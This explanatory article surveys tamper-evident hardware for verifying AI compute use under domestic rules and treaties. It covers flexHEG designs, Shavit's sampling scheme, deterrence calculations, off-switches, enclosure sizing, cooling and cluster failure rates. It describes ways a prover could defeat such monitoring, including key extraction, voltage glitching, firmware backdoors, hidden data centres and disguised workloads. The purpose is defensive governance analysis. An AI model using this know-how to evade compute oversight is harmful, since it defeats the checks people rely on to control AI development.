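# Tamper-evident hardware for AI governance

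## What tamper-evident hardware is and why AI governance has taken it up

Hardware is tamper-evident if physical interference with it leaves a sign that a later check will find. The foil under the cap of a medicine bottle and the seal on an electricity meter both work this way. In AI governance, the term applies to the chips, servers and data centres that companies and states use to train and run AI models. The hope is that a regulator or a rival state could trust records of what those machines did without seeing the models and data inside them.

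Suppose two countries agree to limit the computation either may use to train a model. One of them, the prover (the party that runs the hardware and makes claims about its use), gives the other, the verifier, a log of everything a data centre ran in the past year. A small device beside each chip compiled the log and signed it with a secret key. The largest training run in the log is below the limit. By checking the signature, the verifier can quickly confirm that the device's key signed the log and that nobody has edited it since.

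The signature does not establish that the device was still in its original state. The prover has had the machine for a year, with whatever laboratory tools it chose to buy. Its engineers may have opened the device and copied the key, which would let them sign any log they liked. Or they may have rewired the sensor, so that the device kept signing records of an idle chip while the chip was training the forbidden model. The signature is valid in both cases. Tamper-evident hardware is meant to give the verifier the missing evidence about the device itself.

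### What the words mean

Smith's (2011) encyclopedia entry, *Tamper Evidence*, defines tamper evidence as design and production techniques which ensure that tampering causes an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. A seal therefore gives no evidence if an attacker can open and close it again, or if nobody inspects it after it is broken. Smith gives security seals as the basic example and adds that they are often easy to defeat.

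Two related terms describe different protections. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult and costly, for instance by burying a chip in hard resin, but the verifier may not find out if an attacker gets through. Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and responds immediately, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip. Thales' manual page *Tamper Events* describes a commercial device that guards cryptographic keys. The device halts if someone opens the chassis, and under a stricter setting it also decommissions itself. Products usually combine several of these protections.

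According to Smith, marketing departments like the word "tamper-proof", while the engineers who build such devices treat it as an aspiration. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "tamper-proof" enclosure for AI chips, but the enclosure it describes senses an attack and wipes the secret keys, which makes it tamper-responsive. No enclosure is known to withstand every attacker, so the useful question about any enclosure is what happens when someone gets in.

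Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying what hardware has done, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. It is not sufficient for guaranteeing what the hardware will do, because an owner who no longer minds being caught could break the enclosure openly and carry on computing. Only a device that disables itself would prevent that. Tamper-evident enclosures are probably simpler and faster to build than such devices, since they can likely do without a battery or a self-destruct mechanism.

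### Inside an AI data centre

An accelerator is a chip specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. Stacks of fast memory next to the chip hold the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) while the chip works on them. A frontier model needs far more than one accelerator. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 of them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 over 56 days.

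Petrie and Aarne describe how the pieces fit together in the NVL72, a rack that Nvidia designed for its Blackwell accelerators. Two accelerators, an ordinary processor (CPU) and two network cards form a unit. Two such units fill a tray, a flat drawer that slides into the rack, and eighteen trays make up the 72 accelerators of the name. Nine switches, housed in trays of their own, connect every accelerator in the rack to every other at very high speed. Many racks together form a cluster, and three networks serve it:

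- a back-end network carries data between racks during training;
- a front-end network leads to storage and the internet;
- a management network lets operators monitor the machines through a small controller on each board.

A designer could put a protective barrier around any of these units, from a single chip to the whole building. Someone could record or falsify data on any cable that crosses the barrier.

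Most governance proposals build on security features that the machines already contain. With secure boot, a chip refuses to start firmware (the low-level code that starts and operates a component) unless it has the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. A signature is made with a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Many devices have their own private key and use it for attestation, which means signing a statement about their identity and state, such as which firmware they are running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. CPUs have offered TEEs for years, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they are now appearing in accelerators too, beginning with Nvidia's H100.

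All of these features are much weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. An attacker can install altered firmware and then disturb the chip's supply voltage just as secure boot checks the signature, which can make the check wrongly succeed on a chip without defences against this. TEEs are also vulnerable to physical attacks. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers with a home-made module that cost less than 50 euros. Cloud customers may be able to accept this risk because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers, but in arms control the owner of the building is the party suspected of cheating.

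### Why governance looks to hardware

Chips are harder to copy and easier to see than algorithms or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives three properties that make computing power governable. It is detectable, because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can buy or run inconspicuously. It is excludable, because a government can withhold a physical good from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure what they can do. Very few companies can make these chips, which makes them easier to detect and to withhold.

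Counting accelerators doesn't show what they were used to train. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. A verifier who knows that a site holds 50,000 accelerators can work out how large a model the site could have trained, but needs records of the work to learn what it did train. Ordinary software logs are not reliable records, because whoever administers the computer can edit them or switch the logging off.

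Cryptography offers a way round this in principle. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation had some property while revealing nothing else about it. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, judges that such proofs so far require far too much computation for AI workloads. It also argues that security that does not extend to the hardware is open to many cheap forms of tampering. An international inspectorate with full access would be another solution, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could find or create one they would all trust with their AI secrets, and they propose using hardware in its place.

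The approach covers little beyond large-scale work on specialised chips. Shavit concedes that it would miss small training runs, that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that once someone has trained a forbidden model, copies can spread undetected and run on consumer hardware. A chip-based regime would therefore have to detect the violation during training or soon after.

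### Where the idea came from

The oldest precedent comes from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material and on its own monitoring equipment, and its inspectors later check the seals for signs that they have been opened. The agency used one type, a single-use metal cap, for more than thirty years. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. A newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, is deliberately simple. It has no battery or electronics, and inspectors can verify it on the spot.

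A second line of work comes from banking and computer security. Banks keep the keys that protect card payments in hardware security modules. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines these modules partly by their "tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant" protection of keys. Engineers have built enclosures for such devices for decades. But the devices are small and give off little heat, while a Blackwell accelerator dissipates up to 1,200 watts, so a method that suits them may fail on an accelerator.

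Advocates of more technical work in AI governance were already naming tamper-evident hardware as a task for engineers in 2022. The following year Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed the first detailed scheme for using it. The scheme assumes a prover that wants to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. At random moments, each accelerator's firmware copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory to storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data will match, and keeps the hash where the prover cannot alter it. The prover must later produce a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The prover and the verifier then check, by a procedure that keeps the contents confidential, whether the training described in the transcript would have produced the recorded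 weights.

This scheme depends on the firmware working correctly, so Shavit adds tamper evidence. An owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation and its firmware checks. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from an inspector, especially if the chip also has tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample of chips, or have them brought to a neutral site, to read the stored hashes and look for damage.

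Inspectors need to check only a sample of chips, because a large training run uses many chips and a single incriminating one exposes it. Shavit considered a world with ten million accelerators, each about three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of 10^25 operations. Spread over thirty days, that run would need about 1,300 chips. To catch it with 90% probability within thirty days of its end, inspectors would have to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year. At a thousand chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, somewhat fewer than the 280 inspectors active at the IAEA in 2021. The number of checks grows as chips get faster and as better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation, so the 2023 estimate is probably too low for today. Shavit also assumed that inspectors would recognise a tampered chip, which depends on packaging that nobody had yet built for accelerators.

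A companion study by Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined whether states would tolerate such a regime. The strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, but earlier, weaker ones did. The most notable of these focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker concluded that verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, but only if someone first develops secure, affordable and privacy-preserving ways to check the hardware. Meeting that condition would take a lot of work, including work on tamper evidence.

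Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) then proposed a design for the hardware itself, the flexHEG, in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A small auditable processor, later called the guarantee processor, observes the accelerator's work and signs statements about it, and an enclosure surrounds both chips. In this first version, the enclosure would respond to any attack by wiping all secrets and permanently disabling the accelerator. An early prototype, built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, accompanied the report, though its makers did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

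A three-part series commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency followed in April 2025 and relaxed the design. It made permanent disablement optional, and in the technical part Petrie and Aarne accepted tamper evidence alone for verification. They put a tamper-evident enclosure first among their four recommended development projects. They wanted systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

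Researchers have since proposed alternatives to enclosures. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) list enclosures as one proposal among several, but themselves propose placing network taps, devices that hash all passing data, on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. They arrange the taps so that no single processor needs the trust of both sides, because neither side can easily be sure of a chip that the other may have influenced during design or manufacture. The scheme still depends on physical security, since it works only if no hidden cable or transmitter leads out of the building, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the monitoring of that to others. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise makes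 guards, access controls and inspection a prerequisite, and does not rely on seals or signing keys as the only layer of defence.

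## Deciding what the hardware must guarantee, and against whom

An inspector who finds an enclosure intact has evidence that nobody has opened it since it was sealed. Verifying compliance with a treaty would require answering a much broader question, such as whether a country trained a model above an agreed limit last year. Answering that from an intact enclosure requires several further assumptions. A designer needs to know which of these assumptions the enclosure must support, and against which attackers, before deciding how strong to make it.

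### From an intact enclosure to a claim about AI

Suppose again that a prover hands over a signed log of a year's work, and that inspectors find every enclosure intact. The log supports a claim about that year only if all of these hold:

1. The devices were genuine when the enclosures closed.
2. Nobody has altered them since.
3. Their circuits and software do what the verifier believes they do.
4. They receive the data that bear on the claim, and the prover cannot feed them false data.
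5. They cover every chip that could have broken the rule.

Tamper evidence supports only the assumption that nobody has altered the devices. The other assumptions on the list need separate support and can be false even when the seal works perfectly.

A tamper-evident enclosure protects any backdoor that is already inside when it is sealed. If a state planted a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, an inspector would find no signs of entry. Petrie and Aarne consider this a particular danger for treaties, since the countries under suspicion may also help to design and make the hardware. A country could, for example, push for an enclosure design that it already knows how to defeat with a laser. The defence therefore has to come before sealing. In a companion report on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose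 that independent testers check every guarantee processor and that laboratories image a random sample of finished devices in detail. Each customer would receive a random assortment of devices, so that whoever corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it.

Later tampering matters most for the signing key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that prove their own location. Servers at known places around the world send the chip a challenge, and the time it takes to return a signed reply limits how far away it can be. If someone extracts the key, another machine can sign the replies while the chip works somewhere else.

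Many attacks don't involve tampering with the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne list physical tampering as only one of six ways to attack a flexHEG. An attacker could also exploit a firmware bug, use a backdoor added at the factory, steal the keys that authorise devices, or secretly cable together two clusters that are recorded as separate. The prover could also disguise a workload so that the checking rules misclassify it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a similar gap in signed records of what AI agents do. An operator could quietly replace the audited model with another, and the records would still be complete and correctly signed. Firmware attestation narrows this gap, but it only identifies the code, so every device running flawed firmware will still attest correctly.

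A device can also work exactly as designed and measure something that does not settle the question. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier who reads a machine's power meter, and assumes that nobody can forge the reading. Even in a tamper-evident case, the meter would show only the total draw. The prover chooses the clock speeds, the number formats and what the machine does when idle, all of which affect how much computation a given amount of power represents. The prover can also divide the operations between declared and hidden work as it likes. Nor could the meter confirm that the declared work ran at all. The paper assumes that it did, and leaves the check to other methods such as running the work again.

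Sensor placement also matters. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator, viewed alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. A device that monitors one chip may therefore be unable to recognise a training run spread over thousands. It needs information about how data moves between the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into showing that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and showing that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared use can take place in a known data centre or a hidden one.

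Inside a known data centre, the danger is work that never enters the log. A trusted execution environment makes a record hard to falsify, but the developer can still run other software that keeps no record. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the prover shows that, after the verifier has checked the declared work, too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This standard is demanding. A site with 10,000 accelerators has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so a log that accounts for 95% of them leaves 4.4 million, which is more than the roughly 2.8 million that DeepSeek needed for V3 (2,048 accelerators for 56 days).

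Tamper-evident seals cannot reveal a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie note that a country could secretly make powerful chips without the protection, or stockpile legal ones. A secret site would not affect the claim that one company did not train a forbidden model on its registered machines, but it could falsify the claim that nobody trained one. Aarne and Petrie think most policy goals need some assurance of this wider kind. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to relying on finding secret buildings. They think verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because a large training run can now be split between many sites, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of the size of a contributing site.

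Once some other assumption is weaker than the enclosure, spending more on the enclosure adds nothing to the verifier's confidence.

### Claims about compute and claims about models

The claim being verified determines what the device must record. Some claims concern the amount or kind of computation, such as that a site ran no training job above 10^25 operations. A verifier might check such a claim without identifying a model, but has to account for every chip. Other claims concern a particular set of weights, such as that the model now serving customers is the one that passed the safety tests. To check this, the verifier has to match the weights in use with the weights that were tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a trusted execution environment during both testing and deployment, and confirming that the code and weights are the same. They caution that existing chips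 may not be secure enough for this against a well-resourced state.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a hypothetical treaty that permits only approved models and bans certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. The total number of training operations and the share of chips busy with inference (running a finished model) would reveal little about compliance with such rules. The draft therefore calls for evidence that can identify each pass through a model. Its hardest case is a prover that secretly runs an approved model for a banned purpose, since both the compute totals and the weights would then comply with the treaty. Baker and colleagues add that even a technical rule that can be reliably verified may not address the danger that prompted it.

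That a machine holds the weights the laboratory tested and that nobody has opened the machine are separate assurances. An operator can load different weights over the network without opening the machine. A thief can open it, copy the weights and leave the originals in place, and their hash will still match. Weights can also be copied out over the network, so an unopened machine is not good evidence that they stayed inside.

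Suppose inspectors find a broken enclosure. If it was meant to support a claim about compute, the damage is limited, because the verifier stops relying on that device's records and treats its hours as unaccounted for. But the discovery comes too late if the enclosure was meant to keep weights secret, since a copy works as well as the original and can run on chips outside any monitoring scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari, points out that nobody can recall or patch a model after its developer publishes the weights. The same is true of stolen weights. Finding the break still helps, because the owner can replace its keys and look for the thief, and governments can prepare for others having the model.

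Stealing a model also requires far less tampering than evading rules on how models are developed. Aarne and Petrie expect that such evasion would take many compromised chips. A few would be enough for small violations of rules on deployment or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and one might be enough to extract a powerful model. Enclosures that reveal tampering only when it affects many devices can therefore help enforce a limit on large training runs but do almost nothing to keep model weights secret.

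### Who might attack

Petrie and Aarne describe four settings in which someone might attack the hardware.

| Setting | Attacker | Aim | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | An AI company | Break the rules secretly | A small group of trusted employees |
| Verifying a treaty | A state | Break the treaty secretly | Possibly hundreds of specialists |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state | Escape limits on future use, secretly or openly | Possibly thousands of experts |
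| Protecting a developer's models | An outside thief or a rogue employee | Steal weights or designs | One compromised device may be enough |

A company that wants to deceive its regulator has to keep the plan small, because any employee might report it. It could tamper with a few devices and declare them lost, or exploit a firmware flaw in a way that looks accidental. But fear of whistleblowers is not a complete safeguard. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to cheat emissions tests.

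A state can organise a much larger secret effort, because its security services run such operations as part of their work. The same seal is easier to use when the aim is to protect a developer's own models, because the hardware's owner is then a defender and has a strong incentive to report a broken enclosure that a cheating prover would want to hide.

Ansari sorts attackers by capability. Commercial actors would mostly attack the logic, by exploiting weak firmware checks or arranging workloads to fool a classifier. Well-funded private groups could add selective physical attacks, such as inferring a chip's secrets from its power consumption. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one by one, and regards a backdoor that spreads through a whole production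 run as the more serious threat. On this view, protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and ensure that attacks by states leave evidence.

The argument depends on each additional chip remaining expensive to attack, and Petrie and Aarne are less sure that it would. They think nation-states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. A state that had openly abandoned a treaty could develop one successful attack into a routine procedure and repeat it across many accelerators. The cost per chip hardly matters to a thief who wants model weights.

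Even so, Petrie and Aarne consider the hardware secure enough if most actors, in most circumstances, would lose more by cheating than they would gain. Their precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections. The example is awkward because the convention has no standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Imperfect verification can deter cheating, but only if the chance of discovery is high enough for the stakes.

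### When the risk of discovery is enough

The idea of a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it, comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied protocols that let parties who distrust one another compute a joint result from their private data. Earlier designers had mostly assumed either that participants would follow the protocol, though they might try to learn more than they should, or that they might do anything to cheat. The first assumption led to efficient protocols with weak security, and the second to protocols that were usually too inefficient to use. Aumann and Lindell thought that many people in business, politics and diplomacy would cheat, but not if they were likely to be caught and embarrassed.

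Aumann and Lindell's definition measures the risk of exposure with a deterrence factor, ε. If a strategy would succeed in cheating with probability q, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × q. The requirement has to be proportional to q because a party that behaves honestly 99% of the time gives the others something to detect in only 1% of cases, so no protocol could catch it half the time. Accepting some undetected cheating made the protocols much more efficient. With ε = 1/2, their two-party protocol is only a constant factor slower than the classic one, which assumes that participants follow the protocol. Tamper evidence offers a similar trade-off, since an enclosure that sometimes fails to show an attack may still deter it.

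How much detection is enough depends on the stakes. Let G be what a cheat gains if nobody notices, C the penalty if somebody does, and p the probability of detection. Assume for now that a cheat who is found out pays the penalty and also loses the gain. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pC on average, so it does not pay if

pC > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > G / (G + C).

With G = 10 and C = 100, p must exceed 10/110, or about 9%, so a regime that detected one attempt in ten would be just good enough.

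This result is encouraging but depends heavily on the values assumed. If the prize is a lasting strategic advantage, G might be 1,000 with the penalty unchanged, and p would have to exceed 91%. The penalty may also shrink as the prize grows, because a state with a decisive lead is harder to punish.

The assumption that a caught cheat loses the gain fails for stolen weights, because the thief may keep them. Aumann and Lindell distinguish versions of their definition by whether a caught cheat keeps the gain, and remark that bank robbers are deterred less if they may keep the money after being caught. If the thief keeps the gain even when caught, theft has an expected value of G − pC, which is negative only if the detection probability p exceeds G/C. For G = 10 and C = 100, this raises the threshold only from 9% to 10%, but with a penalty of 20 it rises from 33% to 50%. With a penalty of 10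 or less, even certain detection leaves the thief no worse off than before the theft.

Opening more devices raises p. If each opened enclosure carried an independent 1% chance of discovery, a cheat who opened ten would face a total risk of 9.6%, which is enough to deter cheating in the first example. A thief who needs to open only one faces a 1% risk, so deterring the thief would require a penalty more than a hundred times the value of the weights.

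Deterrence depends on how a potential cheat estimates the risk of being caught. The working paper on low-trust verification concedes that a state could secretly rehearse attacks on replicas and use only those that had proved reliable. It argues that this would still be difficult, because the attacker would have to get through every layer of defence on every attempt. A single failure exposes a covert adversary, whereas an openly hostile one can keep trying. This argument is stronger the more independent the layers are. If one flaw defeats several of them, the attacker can learn a good deal from a successful rehearsal about whether the real attack would work.

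Detection also has to be convincing. A record might fail a check because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and a cheat who can plausibly blame a malfunction may escape the penalty. A verifier who treats every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Aumann and Lindell's basic model has a related weakness, because honest parties who notice cheating cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a later cryptography paper, adds a certificate that they can publish to persuade others. This matters for treaties because the penalty often depends on what other governments believe. In the calculation, p is the probability of evidence that triggers the penalty, which may be much lower than the probability that an inspector notices something odd.

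### When the owner no longer fears discovery

This reasoning assumes that a cheat who is detected loses the gain, so it does not cover an overt adversary, which is willing to break the rules openly. A government that abandons an agreement and keeps the chips on its territory can go on computing with them. If the gain is worth more to it than the penalty, no improvement in detection will deter it.

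This is why Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence as sufficient only for claims about past use. To guarantee that a set of chips will not train a forbidden model next year, the hardware needs a mechanism that can block the training and a tamper response that takes effect before the owner can remove that mechanism. In the calculation, better tamper evidence raises p, and a tamper response reduces G.

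One response to tampering is to erase the device's keys. Without them, the device can no longer sign records or decrypt its stored data, so erasure can protect model weights if it finishes before the attacker can read them. The device must also reveal the tampering so that nobody keeps using it as if it were secure. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, and that operators investigate any accelerator that fails to send one.

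Erasing keys does less to prevent future use, because the accelerator still works unless it needs something that only the erased key could unlock, such as encrypted firmware. Even then, an owner who obtained one usable copy of the firmware could install it on every device, and Petrie and Aarne note that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. They therefore recommend permanently disabling the accelerator when the aim is to restrict its future use.

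The sensors that trigger such a response have to keep working when someone unplugs the machine and act faster than the attacker. False alarms also do more harm, because a self-disabling enclosure destroys a working accelerator where a tamper-evident one prompts an investigation. And the response protects only against attacks that disturb the enclosure, so a state that found a flaw in the software could exploit it across its entire fleet without triggering the sensors.

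The strongest version of the idea is a chip that stops by default. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes accelerators that run only while an outside authority keeps renewing its permission. A command to switch off would be unreliable, because the chips may be in an unknown place, shielded from signals and disconnected from the internet. The chip starts up with an allowance of zero and generates a fresh random number. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the chip checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and when none is left, an essential part of the chip stops working. An owner cannot reuse an old licence, because it matches an old number.

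Thousands of small circuits across the chip would each carry out this procedure independently. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the computation they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

Petrie and Aarne describe a firmware-based variant of renewable licensing in which the authority renews a licence only after auditors have received evidence that recent use met the rules. An owner who breaks the agreement can use the chip only until the remaining allowance runs out. The off-switch does not inspect what the chip does with that allowance, so on its own it limits how long a violation can last but does not prevent one. Shorter licences shorten that time, but they also leave less time to restore contact if the connection to the authority fails.

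Petrie's design is still a proposal. It is mainly meant to withstand a secret project with about a billion dollars and no state behind it, and Petrie treats a state that attacks openly as a more ambitious case. Ansari doubts that the budget of roughly 40,000 transistors per circuit leaves enough room for defences against voltage glitches and secrets leaking through power consumption. Embedded circuits would also arrive slowly. For flexHEG features built into the accelerator, Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work until protected chips replace unprotected ones in frontier development. Many governments would object to a foreign authority that could stop their chips. An off-switch also cannot stop a copied model from running on hardware that lacks one.

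## Choosing how much to enclose: a chip, a server, a rack or a building

An enclosure can be as small as a coating on one chip or as large as the walls of a data centre. Its size determines what an attacker has to break, how heat gets out, how technicians make repairs and how soon anyone could install it.

An attacker can try to read or alter any data that leaves the enclosure, so smaller enclosures need more encryption. Petrie and Aarne give rough estimates of the computation needed for an H100. If the boundary ran between the processor and its memory, encrypting everything that crossed it would take the equivalent of about 11% of the chip's computing power. If the enclosure also held the memory, the fast links to neighbouring accelerators would need encryption, which would take about 3%. If it held a whole group of linked accelerators, only traffic to the wider network would need encryption,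 which would take about 0.5%.

A single break-in exposes more hardware when the enclosure is large. Someone who gets into a sealed NVL72 rack can reach 72 accelerators, and a larger surface has more places for a flaw. An attacker tampering with a protected chip, by contrast, would probably need a tool such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits. Petrie and Aarne add that a larger enclosure around the chip would make it harder to get such tools into position.

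| Boundary | What an attacker must do | Cooling | Repair | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Cut into the package with laboratory tools | Heat passes through the protective layer | Replace the whole sealed unit | Years, with the chip maker's help |
| Server or tray | Open one case without leaving a sign | Air or liquid crosses every case | Replace the tray or reopen it | Sooner, on existing machines |
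| Rack | Open one cabinet to reach dozens of chips | A few large pipes cross the wall | Rely on spares inside or reopen it | Sooner, if racks follow a standard |
| Building | Get past guards and sensors, or find a hidden channel out | Unchanged | Ordinary repairs under observation | Weeks or months, as a goal |

Protection built into the chip needs the chip maker's cooperation and would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years: one to four to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 for older chips to drop out of frontier work. Another company could make an enclosure for a tray or rack and fit it to existing machines, including those in countries that aren't allowed to buy Nvidia's newest chips. But an attacker may find it easier to separate added parts from the accelerator.

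A cabinet-sized enclosure is easier to design for racks that follow a published standard, as the NVL72 does. But *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists competing rack-scale systems from Amazon, AMD and Google, and one cabinet may not fit them all.

### Getting the heat out

Any enclosure has to let out the accelerator's heat. An Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small room heater.

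One option is to place the protective layer between the chip and the metal plate that draws heat away from it. All 1,200 watts then pass through the layer. If they leave through 16 square centimetres of chip face, a tenth of a millimetre of resin with a thermal conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree would make the chip about 75°C hotter, which is far too much. The same thickness of copper would add only about 0.2°C, but a sensing layer also needs electrical insulation, and most insulators carry heat badly. Petrie and Aarne say that a layer in this position has to be very thin and conduct heat very well.

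The enclosure can instead contain both the chip and its cooling plate, with the coolant crossing the wall. Air cooling needs large openings, because removing 1,200 watts with a coolant that warms by 10°C takes about 6,000 litres of air a minute, compared with less than two litres of water. An opening large enough for that much air could also let in a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the opening with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, and using radio waves to check that nobody has disturbed the foam's particular shape.

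Liquid coolant could cross the boundary through a pipe with a similar porous barrier in it. Alternatively, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the seal and pass its heat through a metal wall to a second loop outside, so that no fluid crosses the boundary. That would put a pump inside the seal, where it would be hard to replace. Petrie and Aarne present all of these as options but give no thermal measurements for them.

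Liquid cooling makes rack-sized enclosures more practical because a few large pipes can serve the whole cabinet, but racks are giving off more heat. *Why Vera Rubin Changes Everything About Cooling*, a post on a personal blog by Manish AI, reports that a recent Blackwell rack gives off 142 kilowatts and contains 450 quick-release pipe couplings, while its successor gives off 187 to 227 kilowatts. A leak in any of those couplings would mean opening the sealed cabinet. The successor's trays have no hoses or fans, which should leave fewer parts to fail behind the seal.

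### How often someone would need to get in

For security, it would be best if nobody ever opened an enclosure after sealing it. Large clusters break down too often for that to be easy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built those models, covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The job stopped 466 times. Operators had planned 47 of these interruptions, mostly for maintenance such as firmware upgrades. Meta attributed about 78% of the remaining 419, or some 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The failure rate follows from these figures:

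- 16,384 chips × 54 days ÷ 365 ≈ 2,424 chip-years
- 327 ÷ 2,424 ≈ 0.135 hardware interruptions per chip-year
- 0.135 × 72 ≈ 9.7 a year for a group of 72 chips

A sealed rack of 72 such chips would therefore have a hardware interruption about every 38 days. This estimate applies the H100 failure rate to a rack the size of an NVL72, whereas Meta's racks held 16 accelerators each. By the counts in Meta's table, 268 of the 419 unexpected interruptions (64%) began in the accelerators or their memory. The text gives 58.7%, apparently because the table's percentage for faulty GPUs does not match its count.

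Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 accelerators, and again attributes 78% to hardware. At eight accelerators per server, as in the Llama 3 cluster, this is an improvement on 2024. But with 100,000 accelerators, the paper puts the failure rate at one every 18 minutes, nearly three times as high per chip as on the 32,000-accelerator job. A much smaller project, *LLM360 K2* (2025), had hardware trouble almost every week with 480 accelerators.

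| Training job | Accelerators | Hardware interruptions per chip-year | Per year for 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 0.135 | 9.7 |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 0.08 | 5.9 |
| Meta's figure for the largest scale, if 78% are hardware | 100,000 | 0.23 | 16 |
| K2 | 480 | About 0.1 | About 8 |

Many interruptions do not require anyone to touch the machine. Only three of those in the Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest. That count probably understates the number of repairs, because automation can keep a job running by moving it off a faulty server that someone still has to fix. But the number of interruptions overstates the number of broken parts. In the later job, rebooting fixed most faults in the operating system's kernel, a firmware bug caused many of the drive failures, and 37 interruptions from numerical errors came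 from only seven machines. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. If that rate is per eight-chip server, 72 chips would have about two to five failures a year.

The number of spare chips a sealed rack needs depends on the share of interruptions that permanently disable a chip, which neither of Meta's tables gives. If that share is one in ten, a rack would lose about one chip a year at the Llama 3 rate, or about four over the four years it might stay useful at the frontier. It could easily lose more. If failures are independent, the rack would need about seven spare accelerators to have a 95% chance of lasting that long without being opened.

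Seven spares would add about 10% to the number of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it, and 20% with high-level political or corporate support. A sealed rack would need that high-level support even if seven spares were enough, which is a fairly optimistic assumption. If every hardware interruption disabled a chip, about 30 of the rack's 72 chips would be dead after four years.

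Spare accelerators must also be able to take over from failed ones. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be simpler in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where the chips form a grid and one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Spare accelerators don't help when other components fail. Lenovo Press lists up to eight solid-state drives in each of the NVL72's eighteen compute trays, so a seal around the whole rack could also enclose up to 144 drives.

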